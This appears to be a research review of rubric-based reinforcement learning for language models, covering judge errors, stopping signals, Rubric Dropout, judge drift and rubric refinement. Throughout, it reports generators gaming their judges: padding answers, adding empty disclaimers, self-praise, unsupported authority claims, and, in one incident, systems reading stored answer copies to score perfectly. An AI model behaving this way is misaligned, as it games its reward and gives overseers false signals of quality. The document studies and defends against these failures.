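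In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require telling the user to call an ambulance and not to drive, and the response might mention only the ambulance. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the response implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

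The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The grading instructions already told the judges to pass a criterion only if a response met every part of it, so firmer instructions may not help much. Splitting compound criteria before training, as RRD does, looks more promising because the judge then grades each part separately.

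### When to stop training

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the generator and the rubrics. The generator writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the generator finds each response with the rubric in view and without it:

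gap = average per token of [log P(response, given the prompt) − log P(response, given the prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.4 means that hiding the rubric makes a typical token about two thirds as likely, since exp(−0.4) is 0.67. The gap moves towards zero as the generator learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

Responses written with the rubric in view make a good target because the panel scores them much higher. On medical prompts, the untrained generator scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. If the generator starts to exploit the judge's mistakes, the responses it writes without the rubric stop getting closer to the target.

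In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it never indicated a need to stop early. In a further check on medical runs with the weak judge, at three generator sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

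The gap can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because the rubric defines the gap's target. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though the responses had got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

To look for omissions, the researchers compared the original model with the final model from the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models judged 500 pairs of responses with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

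Judge error can't easily explain this reversal, since the same frontier models graded the responses both times. When grading without the rubric, the models also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical test: before | after | HealthBench: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
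| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Scores still fell less when the judge was stronger. In ratings from GPT-5.4 alone, the overall score fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the science generator trained with the strong judge beat its original version on only 37.6% of prompts when the graders had no rubric.

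Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for including something. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. A generator can therefore raise its score by adding material, and it loses little if some of that material is wrong or irrelevant.

The generator's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses met more of the criteria for including content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the graders' safety ratings fell slightly. Adding standard warnings satisfied the rubric without making the advice safer in the graders' view.

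This evidence is correlational. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with meeting those criteria. Longer answers seem to contain more mistakes mainly because they make more claims. The researchers did not train a second generator on a rebalanced rubric, which would test the proposed cause directly. They list that as future work, along with adding criteria during training as OnlineRubrics does.

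The size of the reversal also depends on the graders' instructions. The graders had no prompt-specific rubric, but they were told to look for false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a response three times as long with the same error rate gets a lower mark. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize the long answers with several errors that training had produced. Human readers might prefer the original model by a smaller margin, but none compared the responses in the study.

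On HealthBench prompts, the graders without a rubric preferred the original on only about 57% of the prompts that had a clear majority under both kinds of grading. The paper links the weaker effect to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. This balance can't explain the milder ratings in the table, because those graders didn't see the rubrics and the generator was the same. A simpler reason may be that responses to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7.

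Each main configuration was trained only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary across random seeds. The finding on judge error is less likely to be due to chance, because the results were similar in two fields and at three generator sizes. The evidence on omission comes entirely from language models' judgments.

### How soon a generator exploits a bias

A real judge has many biases at once, and researchers can't observe the true quality of a response directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

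judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In this model, reward hacking means that training raises the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. To make the terms visible, the researchers planted a known bias. A second judge looked for one feature and added a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were specific words, phrases wishing the user well, self-praise and a fixed structure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter generator with one planted bias at a time, on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the generator learned to exploit the bonus while its rubric score levelled off or fell.

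They dated the onset of hacking to the first step that showed both a clear gap between the reward and the rubric score and frequent use of the feature among high-scoring responses. They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

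| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Features that accompanied good responses became common first. This makes sense because an update that reinforces a good response also reinforces whatever else is in it. The pattern appeared in both datasets, but each had only three runs.

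After onset, a bias seemed to spread faster when the generator could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, the generator produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The fixed structure also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Some of the damage would be easy to miss. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the generator's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But when the researchers planted the same bias in the instruction-following data, the generator scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 8.5 for the generator trained without the bias. The Arena-Hard judge may also give higher scores to self-praise.

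Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It receives prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early responses with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count it and narrows down the step where it began. Across six runs, the best version missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, while general-purpose coding agents missed it by 33 to 70. A simpler monitor that read samples from isolated steps found no hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

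The agent finds the problem but doesn't fix it. A single planted bias is also probably easier to spot than the overlapping biases of a real judge. The experiment treats the ordinary rubric score as true quality, so an agent tested this way could miss the kind of omission that Mahmoud and colleagues found, where the rubric score is misleading.

### Predicting exploitation before training

By the time a log shows reward hacking, the generator has already learned it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict which weakness a generator will exploit first. Training can reinforce a worthless kind of answer only if the generator sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They combine the two rates into a measure called exposure:

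exposure = (responses per training step) × (share of responses of that kind) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.13% of the starting generator's responses were unsupported claims of authority. The judge accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted responses per step. Another 0.59% were empty assurances that a proof exists. The judge accepted 90% of these, for an exposure of 1.4. An audit of the judge alone would have flagged the empty assurances as the greater danger. But the generator exploited the claims of authority first, at step 60, within the predicted window of steps 44 to 153.

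The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on maths problems, with judges that compared its answer with a known one. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer and ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The generator exploited the judge in 12 of these runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of weaknesses for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and they recorded the predictions beforehand. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

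A more accurate judge wasn't always harder to exploit. A fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally, while the original model was right on 93.3%. On hard problems, generators exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

Generators exploited judges only on hard problems, and GRPO helps explain why. Early in training, exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems, so an accepted fake scored well above its group's average and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, most responses passed, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

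Blocking one weakness gave little protection. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the kind of answer the generator had exploited first. The generator exploited another kind, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than it had without the rule. Exposure also predicts only which weakness the generator exploits first. In several runs, the generator later shifted to another weakness that the judge accepted more often.

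The method still needs to be tested on rubrics. The untrained generator gave worthless answers so rarely (19 in 174,760 responses) that the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data, and they studied only kinds of worthless answer they already knew about. In the 24 runs with the study's four core judges, exposure was only modestly better than acceptance rates at separating exploited weaknesses from unexploited ones. It scored 0.974 against 0.937 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

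Even so, the idea may help explain the judge errors in medicine and science. Generators produce partly complete answers all the time, so training can still reinforce many false successes even if the judge accepts only some of these answers.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the judge and the rubric unchanged but removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same reduced set, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one request, so the method needs no extra judging.

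The idea is that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, no longer earns a reward at every step. The arithmetic shows which responses the method affects most. Let c_k be the amount that criterion k adds to a response's lead over its group, and let f be the share of criteria removed. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lead has

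mean = (1 − f) · Σ c_k

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ c_k²

Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 0.5 chance of being dropped (f = 0.5), both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for responses that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

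They tested the method with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored responses on two benchmarks not used in training. Without dropout, the reference score of the 8-billion-parameter medical generator peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses kept rising to 72. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall for learned reward models. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

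The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

| Generator | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Every dropout setting did at least as well as the fixed reward, and the gains in science were fairly large. In a wider test on the 8-billion-parameter medical generator, dropout rates from 20% to 50% all helped, and 50% worked best. At 60%, the score fell to 27.7, below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The researchers recommend rates of 30% to 50%.

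The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Almost every result comes from a single run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical generator with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between runs with the same settings is larger than any of the medical gains.

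Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so removing one criterion can leave a near-copy in place. If two criteria cover the same requirement, 50% dropout removes both only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons the paper reports. The largest gain uses the weaker of the two repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

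The researchers also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. Late in training, its medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged reward. They suggest that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria the generator is learning to exploit. They tested only a simplified version in one run, but the result is another reason to be cautious about choosing criteria by variance.

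Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science generator still lost 16.4 points from its peak, and the training judge's scores were still 29.5 points above the reference judge's on average. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would give a generator that scores 31.2, better than the 30.1 that the dropout run averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is, and the self-internalization gap might make it less necessary.

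*Rubric Armor* (2026) points out that methods applied during training don't fix defects in the rubric itself. Randomly dropping criteria can't add a missing one, such as a penalty for irrelevant detail. Both judges in the dropout experiments graded with rubrics, so the results don't show whether graders without a rubric would prefer the trained generator to the original.

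## Does a judge drift when its rubric is refined?

A rubric with no penalty for irrelevant detail will keep that flaw until someone edits it, but each edit risks judge drift. Researchers use "drift" for at least three different events.

Sometimes the judge and its rubric stay the same while the outputs change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people when the cases it grades change. Sometimes the judge model stays the same but a person or another model rewrites its rubric. Sometimes training changes the judge's own weights, so the same response and rubric can get a different score.

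Most methods that refine rubrics keep the judge frozen, so most of the evidence concerns new outputs and rewritten rubrics. Rubric-ARM and Self-Rewarding models are exceptions because they also train the judge. In co-evolution, outputs and criteria change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a fall in the judge's agreement with people.

### When only the outputs change

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on maths problems, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge had no access to the correct answers. A formal verifier checked the judge's verdicts but did not affect the reward.

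One task was to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions, and the judge initially rejected nearly every wrong answer under all four. During training, the generator found wrong answers that the judge accepted under the three less explicit versions, so its reward rose above its true success rate. Under the most explicit version, the generator improved by about 20%, similar to its improvement when the verifier supplied the reward.

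On the second task, integration, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The share of incorrect answers it accepted rose gradually during training, but the generator kept improving on test problems. Some of the answers counted as wrongly accepted may have been correct but in a format that the verifier couldn't read.

A judge's error rate can rise even as the generator improves. Suppose the generator gets 50 of 100 problems wrong, with 40 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. If the judge accepts 5% of the obvious mistakes and 30% of the subtle ones, it accepts 5 of the 50 wrong answers, or 10%. After training has removed half the obvious mistakes, it accepts 4 of 30, or about 13%. The judge hasn't changed and accepts fewer wrong answers in total, but its error rate is higher because a larger share of the remaining mistakes are subtle. Simonds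 and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a fall in the number of correctly rejected answers, which fits this pattern.

On harder problems from a university integration contest, the self-judged generator gained 8 points, reaching 43%, then levelled off. The researchers suspect the frozen judge limited further gains. But a judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the generator. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger generator rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%.

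*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on AI systems that review contracts and assess code, describes a fixed judge that became far less informative. A language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the systems' instructions to raise their scores, without changing any weights. In one suite, a judge compared each explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's explanation. The optimiser made the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects didn't change.

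This is one incident on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect, but it shows that a score's meaning can change even when the judge and rubric stay the same.

### When the text of the rubric changes

Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether rewriting a rubric can restore a judge's lost agreement with human ratings. They used conversations between online shoppers and chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge predicted the average human rating for each of 500 conversation turns. At six points, a stronger model wrote twelve candidate rubrics based on recent human ratings. The system kept the candidate that came closest to the ratings, or the current rubric if no candidate was better. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated conversations.

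They also tried adding selected examples to the judge's instructions without changing the rubric. The table gives the average distance from the human ratings (lower is better) on streams that began with low-rated conversations. The percentages compare each result with that of the original instructions.

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
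| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 0.37 (58.0% better) | 0.66 (12.1% worse) | 0.69 (10.8% better) | 0.52 (24.9% better) |
| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 0.34 (59.2% better) | 1.04 (11.0% worse) | 0.84 (16.0% better) | 0.59 (38.6% better) |
| Gemma 4, added examples | 0.56 (39.7% better) | 0.53 (39.5% better) | 0.57 (33.8% better) | 0.54 (32.1% better) |

The rewritten rubrics were the most accurate before the change and worse than no revision just after it. For GPT-5.4-nano, the percentages imply that the original instructions' error fell from over 0.8 to about 0.6 at the change. So the new conversations were harder for rubrics that the system had fitted to the old ones, but not in general. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with overspecialisation, though their experiment doesn't prove it.

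All twelve tested combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage just after the change. By the end, all of them beat the original instructions again, but most didn't return to their earlier level. Revising as soon as recent errors became large cut the overall error of one rubric-rewriting method from 0.53 to 0.47.

This recovery relied on an immediate human rating for every turn, which no real training run would have. The chatbots also weren't learning from the judge, so they couldn't learn to exploit its mistakes. A generator's outputs change continually during training, and a rubric fitted to last week's outputs may produce the same kind of error on this week's.

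Wahi had less success improving a judge by rewriting its rubric. The judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi revised its instructions over six rounds.

| Round | Change | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
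| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the criteria produced no clear improvement. The gain came in the last round, which kept the rubric's wording and made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but has to follow a required output order.

Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories that the paper calls expert-labelled. A model calibrated to within 0.3 points of those engineers, on average, scored the other 39, so the experiment mostly measures agreement with another model. The final gain is only three repositories over the starting point, from a single run.

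The last version of the instructions had matched 80% of the human scores on a tuning subset of 15 repositories. If 12 of its 28 matches came from that subset, it matched only 16 of the other 39 repositories, or 41%. The drop could be due to overfitting to the subset or to the other labels coming from a different source.

Average error can also be a misleading target. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no scores, so the software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. Used as a reward for GRPO, it would have caused advantage collapse on every prompt. Some of the early gains from rewritten rubrics in *PromptOps* may similarly have come from guessing the typical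 rating better, which would explain why they vanished when the mix of ratings changed.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang et al., 2026) finds that editing a rubric can shift a judge's preferences on material outside the benchmark, even when the edited rubric still passes the benchmark.

Refinement can also bring a rubric closer to human standards. *SkillCoach* (2026) compares original and refined rubrics for grading how AI agents use stored skills. Human annotators had listed the key points a grader should check in each task. The refined rubrics covered 83.70% of these points, up from 71.56% for the originals. A language model matched the rubrics to the points, and the paper describes the result as a judge-assisted audit rather than a new study with human annotators. Better coverage is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the scores agree more closely with people's.

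### When the old rubric decides what counts as better

The risk of drift is greatest when a refined rubric earns its reward by agreeing with its predecessor. Suppose the current rubric scores a long response, B, at 0.60 and a more accurate one, A, at 0.55. The gap is small, so the developer rewards the rubric writer for widening it in the same order:

reward = (new score of B) − (new score of A)

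The rubric writer proposes two candidates.

| Rubric | Score of B | Score of A | Reward from the old order | Reward if a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Candidate 1 exaggerates the old rubric's mistake and earns a reward, while Candidate 2 corrects the mistake and earns a penalty. One human label in favour of A reverses the subtraction, so Candidate 1 is penalised and Candidate 2 is rewarded. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that follows the old order in this way, with limits that would turn the two rewards into 1 and −1.

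If candidate 1 becomes the new rubric, the generator learns to write more like B. The next revision then starts from a gap of 0.50 in the wrong direction, so the mistake looks well established.

A rubric needs refining most when its scores are close together, which is also when their order is least reliable. Suppose a sound rubric would score A higher than B by 0.05 on average, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. B would score higher about 36% of the time, and the rubric writer would then learn from the wrong order.

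Random mistakes partly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards long responses doesn't. Suppose the old rubric orders only 40% of the pairs affected by this bias correctly, while people order 90% correctly. If a candidate rubric earns 1 for matching the order it is given and −1 for contradicting it, an accurate rubric would average −0.2 on pairs ordered by the old rubric and 0.8 on pairs ordered by people. People would need to label at least a fifth of the pairs for an accurate rubric to avoid a negative average reward.

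The order of the responses can come from a source other than the old rubric, such as the preference labels in Rubric-ARM. Li and colleagues order the responses by age, which is only partly independent of the old rubric.

### When the evaluator is in training

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with rubrics it writes for itself. The model searches for facts relevant to a prompt and turns them into yes-or-no criteria. A judge applies the criteria, and GRPO trains the generator on the share of them its output meets. The trained generator then writes the rubrics for the next round. The table shows three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model.

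| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 69.9 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.4 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| LocalSearchBench | 36.0 | 36.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| GPQA | 50.8 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 81.8 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

The average over the six benchmarks rose from 58.6 to 60.8 in the first round, then fell to 60.2 and rose to 61.2. Most of the benefit came from the first set of self-written rubrics. The gains were largest on the last three benchmarks, which have known answers, so they can't just reflect a judge's preferences.

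The rubrics changed a great deal. The share containing a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in round 1 to 41.7% in round 2. To check whether the rubrics mattered and not just the extra training, Mei and colleagues restarted from the original model using only one round's rubrics. The results closely matched those of the continuous run, including the dip in round 2.

They then continued on purpose for too long with a 30-billion-parameter model. They tracked polarisation, the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99, and proposed stopping when

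P_n > max(0.15, 2 × P_(n−1))

where P_n is the polarisation in round n. It was 0.096 in round 1, 0.054 in round 2 and 0.195 in round 3. The limit for round 3 was 0.15, so the rule said to stop. In round 4, the average score on research tasks collapsed from 51.3 to 22.7, and in round 5 training broke down entirely. Mei and colleagues explain this as compounding distortion, with each generator passing on the faults of the rubrics that trained it.

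A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But the rule comes from the same runs it explains, so it needs testing on others. Polarisation also measures how well a rubric separates responses rather than whether it ranks them correctly. A rubric that ranked responses in the wrong order would never trigger the rule if its scores were spread smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8.

An evaluator can also fall behind the generator, so stopping its training early is only a partial solution. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compares two ways to keep training an evaluator after the generator has improved. Training on the generator's current responses gave larger gains, while training on responses from the original generator could make the evaluator worse.

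No study appears to have measured agreement with people at regular points while a generator and its rubric writer or judge train together. *PromptOps* tracks human ratings throughout, but its chatbots don't learn. Simonds and colleagues track a verifier's verdicts throughout, but their judge and its instructions stay fixed within each run. Li and colleagues compare their rubrics with expert ones on health and research questions, which shows how well the trained rubric writer does but not whether agreement rose or fell during training. A better benchmark score can't replace this measurement, since the integration experiment showed that a generator can improve while its judge's error rate rises.

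### Safeguards

Held-out human labels are the most direct protection. They need to cover the generator's current outputs as well as old ones. A fixed set of old responses can reveal that a rubric or judge has changed, but it can't expose mistakes on kinds of responses that appeared after people labelled it.

The set also has to be large enough. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of labelled pairs, the standard error is about 3 points with 200 pairs and 9 points with 19. Wahi's largest held-out set had 19 cases. The score on that set rose by 10.5 points, or two cases, while the training score rose by 11.1, which is mildly reassuring. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, too few to detect anything smaller than a collapse.

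Labels can be wrong too. In one of Wahi's suites, a software fault reversed some human verdicts, so a system that correctly reported missing tax clauses appeared to be making mistakes. The optimiser therefore deleted the tax rules from its instructions.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) trains agents to predict court judgments. It keeps its rubrics fixed during each update of the generator, so scores within an update remain comparable. Between rounds, it refines the rubrics using held-out comparisons between agent runs. People could also check a new rubric at this point, before any training depends on it.

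A frozen reference judge is cheaper than repeated labelling. With fixed rubrics, researchers have used reference judges to show that training rewards kept rising after quality had peaked. Reference judges should be able to detect the same problem when rubrics change, provided they are separate from the judge that supplies the reward. The frozen judge in Li and colleagues' method isn't separate, because the generator and rubric writer both train on its scores. A reference judge can also lose accuracy on new outputs, so it needs to be checked occasionally against human judgments.

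Shan and Shao propose measuring drift with a fixed set of responses:

drift = 1 − (correlation between a criterion's current scores and its original scores)

Shan and Shao say that this measure still needs testing. One problem is that it treats the original scores as correct. If it compared whole rubrics on responses A and B, candidate 1 would have a drift of 0 because it preserves the original order, and candidate 2 would have the maximum drift of 2 because it corrects that order. They suggest anchoring the scores to human annotations or a strong, fixed judge, which would avoid this problem if the anchor preferred A.

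Retaining the original criteria limits how far a revision can move the reward. The best evidence comes from EvoRubrics, which did better with prepared rubrics as an anchor than without them. In *PromptOps*, adding examples while leaving the rubric intact kept Gemma 4's error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout, but barely helped GPT-5.4-nano. The original criteria also offer less protection when new ones make up about half the total weight, and in the chemistry example from OnlineRubrics they made up nearly that much.

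Deterministic checks can stop some bad revisions before they affect training. Wahi's system runs fixed rules on every proposed change, and a language model reviewer can't overrule them. Over about 50 rounds of revision, the rules and later checks blocked or reversed 13 changes or results:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Score fell after the change | 6 |
| New instructions told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
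| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| System passed a case that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six changes that later lowered the score, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a revision was a poor substitute for testing it. The rule for reversing such changes is mechanical, but it relies on a score that comes from a language model in some suites. In those suites, a harmful change would be kept if the judge scored it too highly.

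The impossible case, whose expected answer made no sense, revealed that some systems had found stored copies of the answers. These systems scored 100% on a contract suite, including on that case. Without access to the files, one of them scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

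## Do refined rubrics produce better generators?

Judge drift would be a more acceptable risk if refined rubrics reliably produced better generators. Several studies report gains, but their apparent size depends on which fixed rubric the researchers chose for comparison.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts with the same judge, and refines the rubric for only one of them. Both copies should get the same total budget, not just the same number of generator updates, because refinement takes extra rubric writing and judging, and a developer could have put that effort into a better fixed rubric.

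A fair comparison needs a good fixed rubric. Gunjal and colleagues gained 3.9 points on HealthBench just by showing the rubric writer a reference answer, so a refined rubric may do better only because the fixed one was hastily written. The evaluator should not be used in training, and each method needs several runs, since two runs with identical settings in the dropout experiments ended 3.1 points apart.

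Generators trained on fixed rubrics often peak and then decline, so comparing final checkpoints favours any method that delays the decline. Stopping the fixed-rubric run at its peak might narrow the difference between fixed and refined rubrics.

Three studies from 2026 come closest to this standard. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refines rubrics for writing video scripts. *EvoRubric*, which is separate from Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics, trains one model to both answer prompts and write criteria. Chen and colleagues' RACE method uses the scores to determine when to refine rubrics.

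| Study | Same starting model and judge | Extra cost of refinement | Evaluator | Runs | Fixed rubrics written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | 7.8% more requests, plus a strong rubric writer | GPT-5.4, which also revised the rubrics | 4 | GPT-5.4 |
| *EvoRubric* | Yes | Four new sets of criteria per prompt at each visit | Claude Sonnet 4.6, not used in training | 3 | The untrained generator, or experts in one test |
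| Chen and colleagues | Yes, but rivals' scores come from another paper | About 200 rubric updates | Mostly answer keys and unit tests | 3 for RACE | GPT-4.1 or the untrained generator |

### Replacing criteria that every output meets

Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator to write scripts for 2D animation, 3D animation and live action. GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each request after comparing eight scripts from the untrained generator, and Qwen3.7-Plus judged the scripts during training.

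The RARE method keeps a criterion as long as it separates the scripts. When all eight scripts in a GRPO group get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace that criterion. It can replace up to three at a time. The judge rescores the same eight scripts before the update. Each new criterion keeps the maximum score of the old one, so the weights don't change. In one example, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested for a ghost story. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one on whether the plot explains its supernatural events, and the scores then ranged from zero to full marks.

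The researchers tried new criteria that rewarded strengths, new criteria that penalised flaws seen in the scripts, and a mixture of the two. In a separate version, all requests for a given video type shared one rubric, which GPT-5.4 periodically rewrote. The untrained generator scored 63.66 out of 100.

| Training reward | One rubric per request | One rubric per video type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 71.98 | 72.81 |
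| RARE, rewarding strengths | 73.96 | – |
| RARE, mixed | 74.63 | – |
| RARE, penalising flaws | 75.80 | – |
| RARE, periodic rewriting | – | 73.89 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 | – |
| Meta Policy Optimization, adapted | – | 71.61 |

The paper's headline result is that the flaw-based version scored 3.82 points higher than the version with fixed rubrics for each request. It scored 2.99 points higher than the version with a shared fixed rubric, which was the stronger baseline. GPT-5.4 marked each script out of 24, so 2.99 points is about 0.7 of a mark.

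Both earlier refinement methods finished below the matching fixed rubric. Tian and colleagues adapted them to script writing, and the original developers might have got better results from them. But refinement doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when it happens as often as in the successful version.

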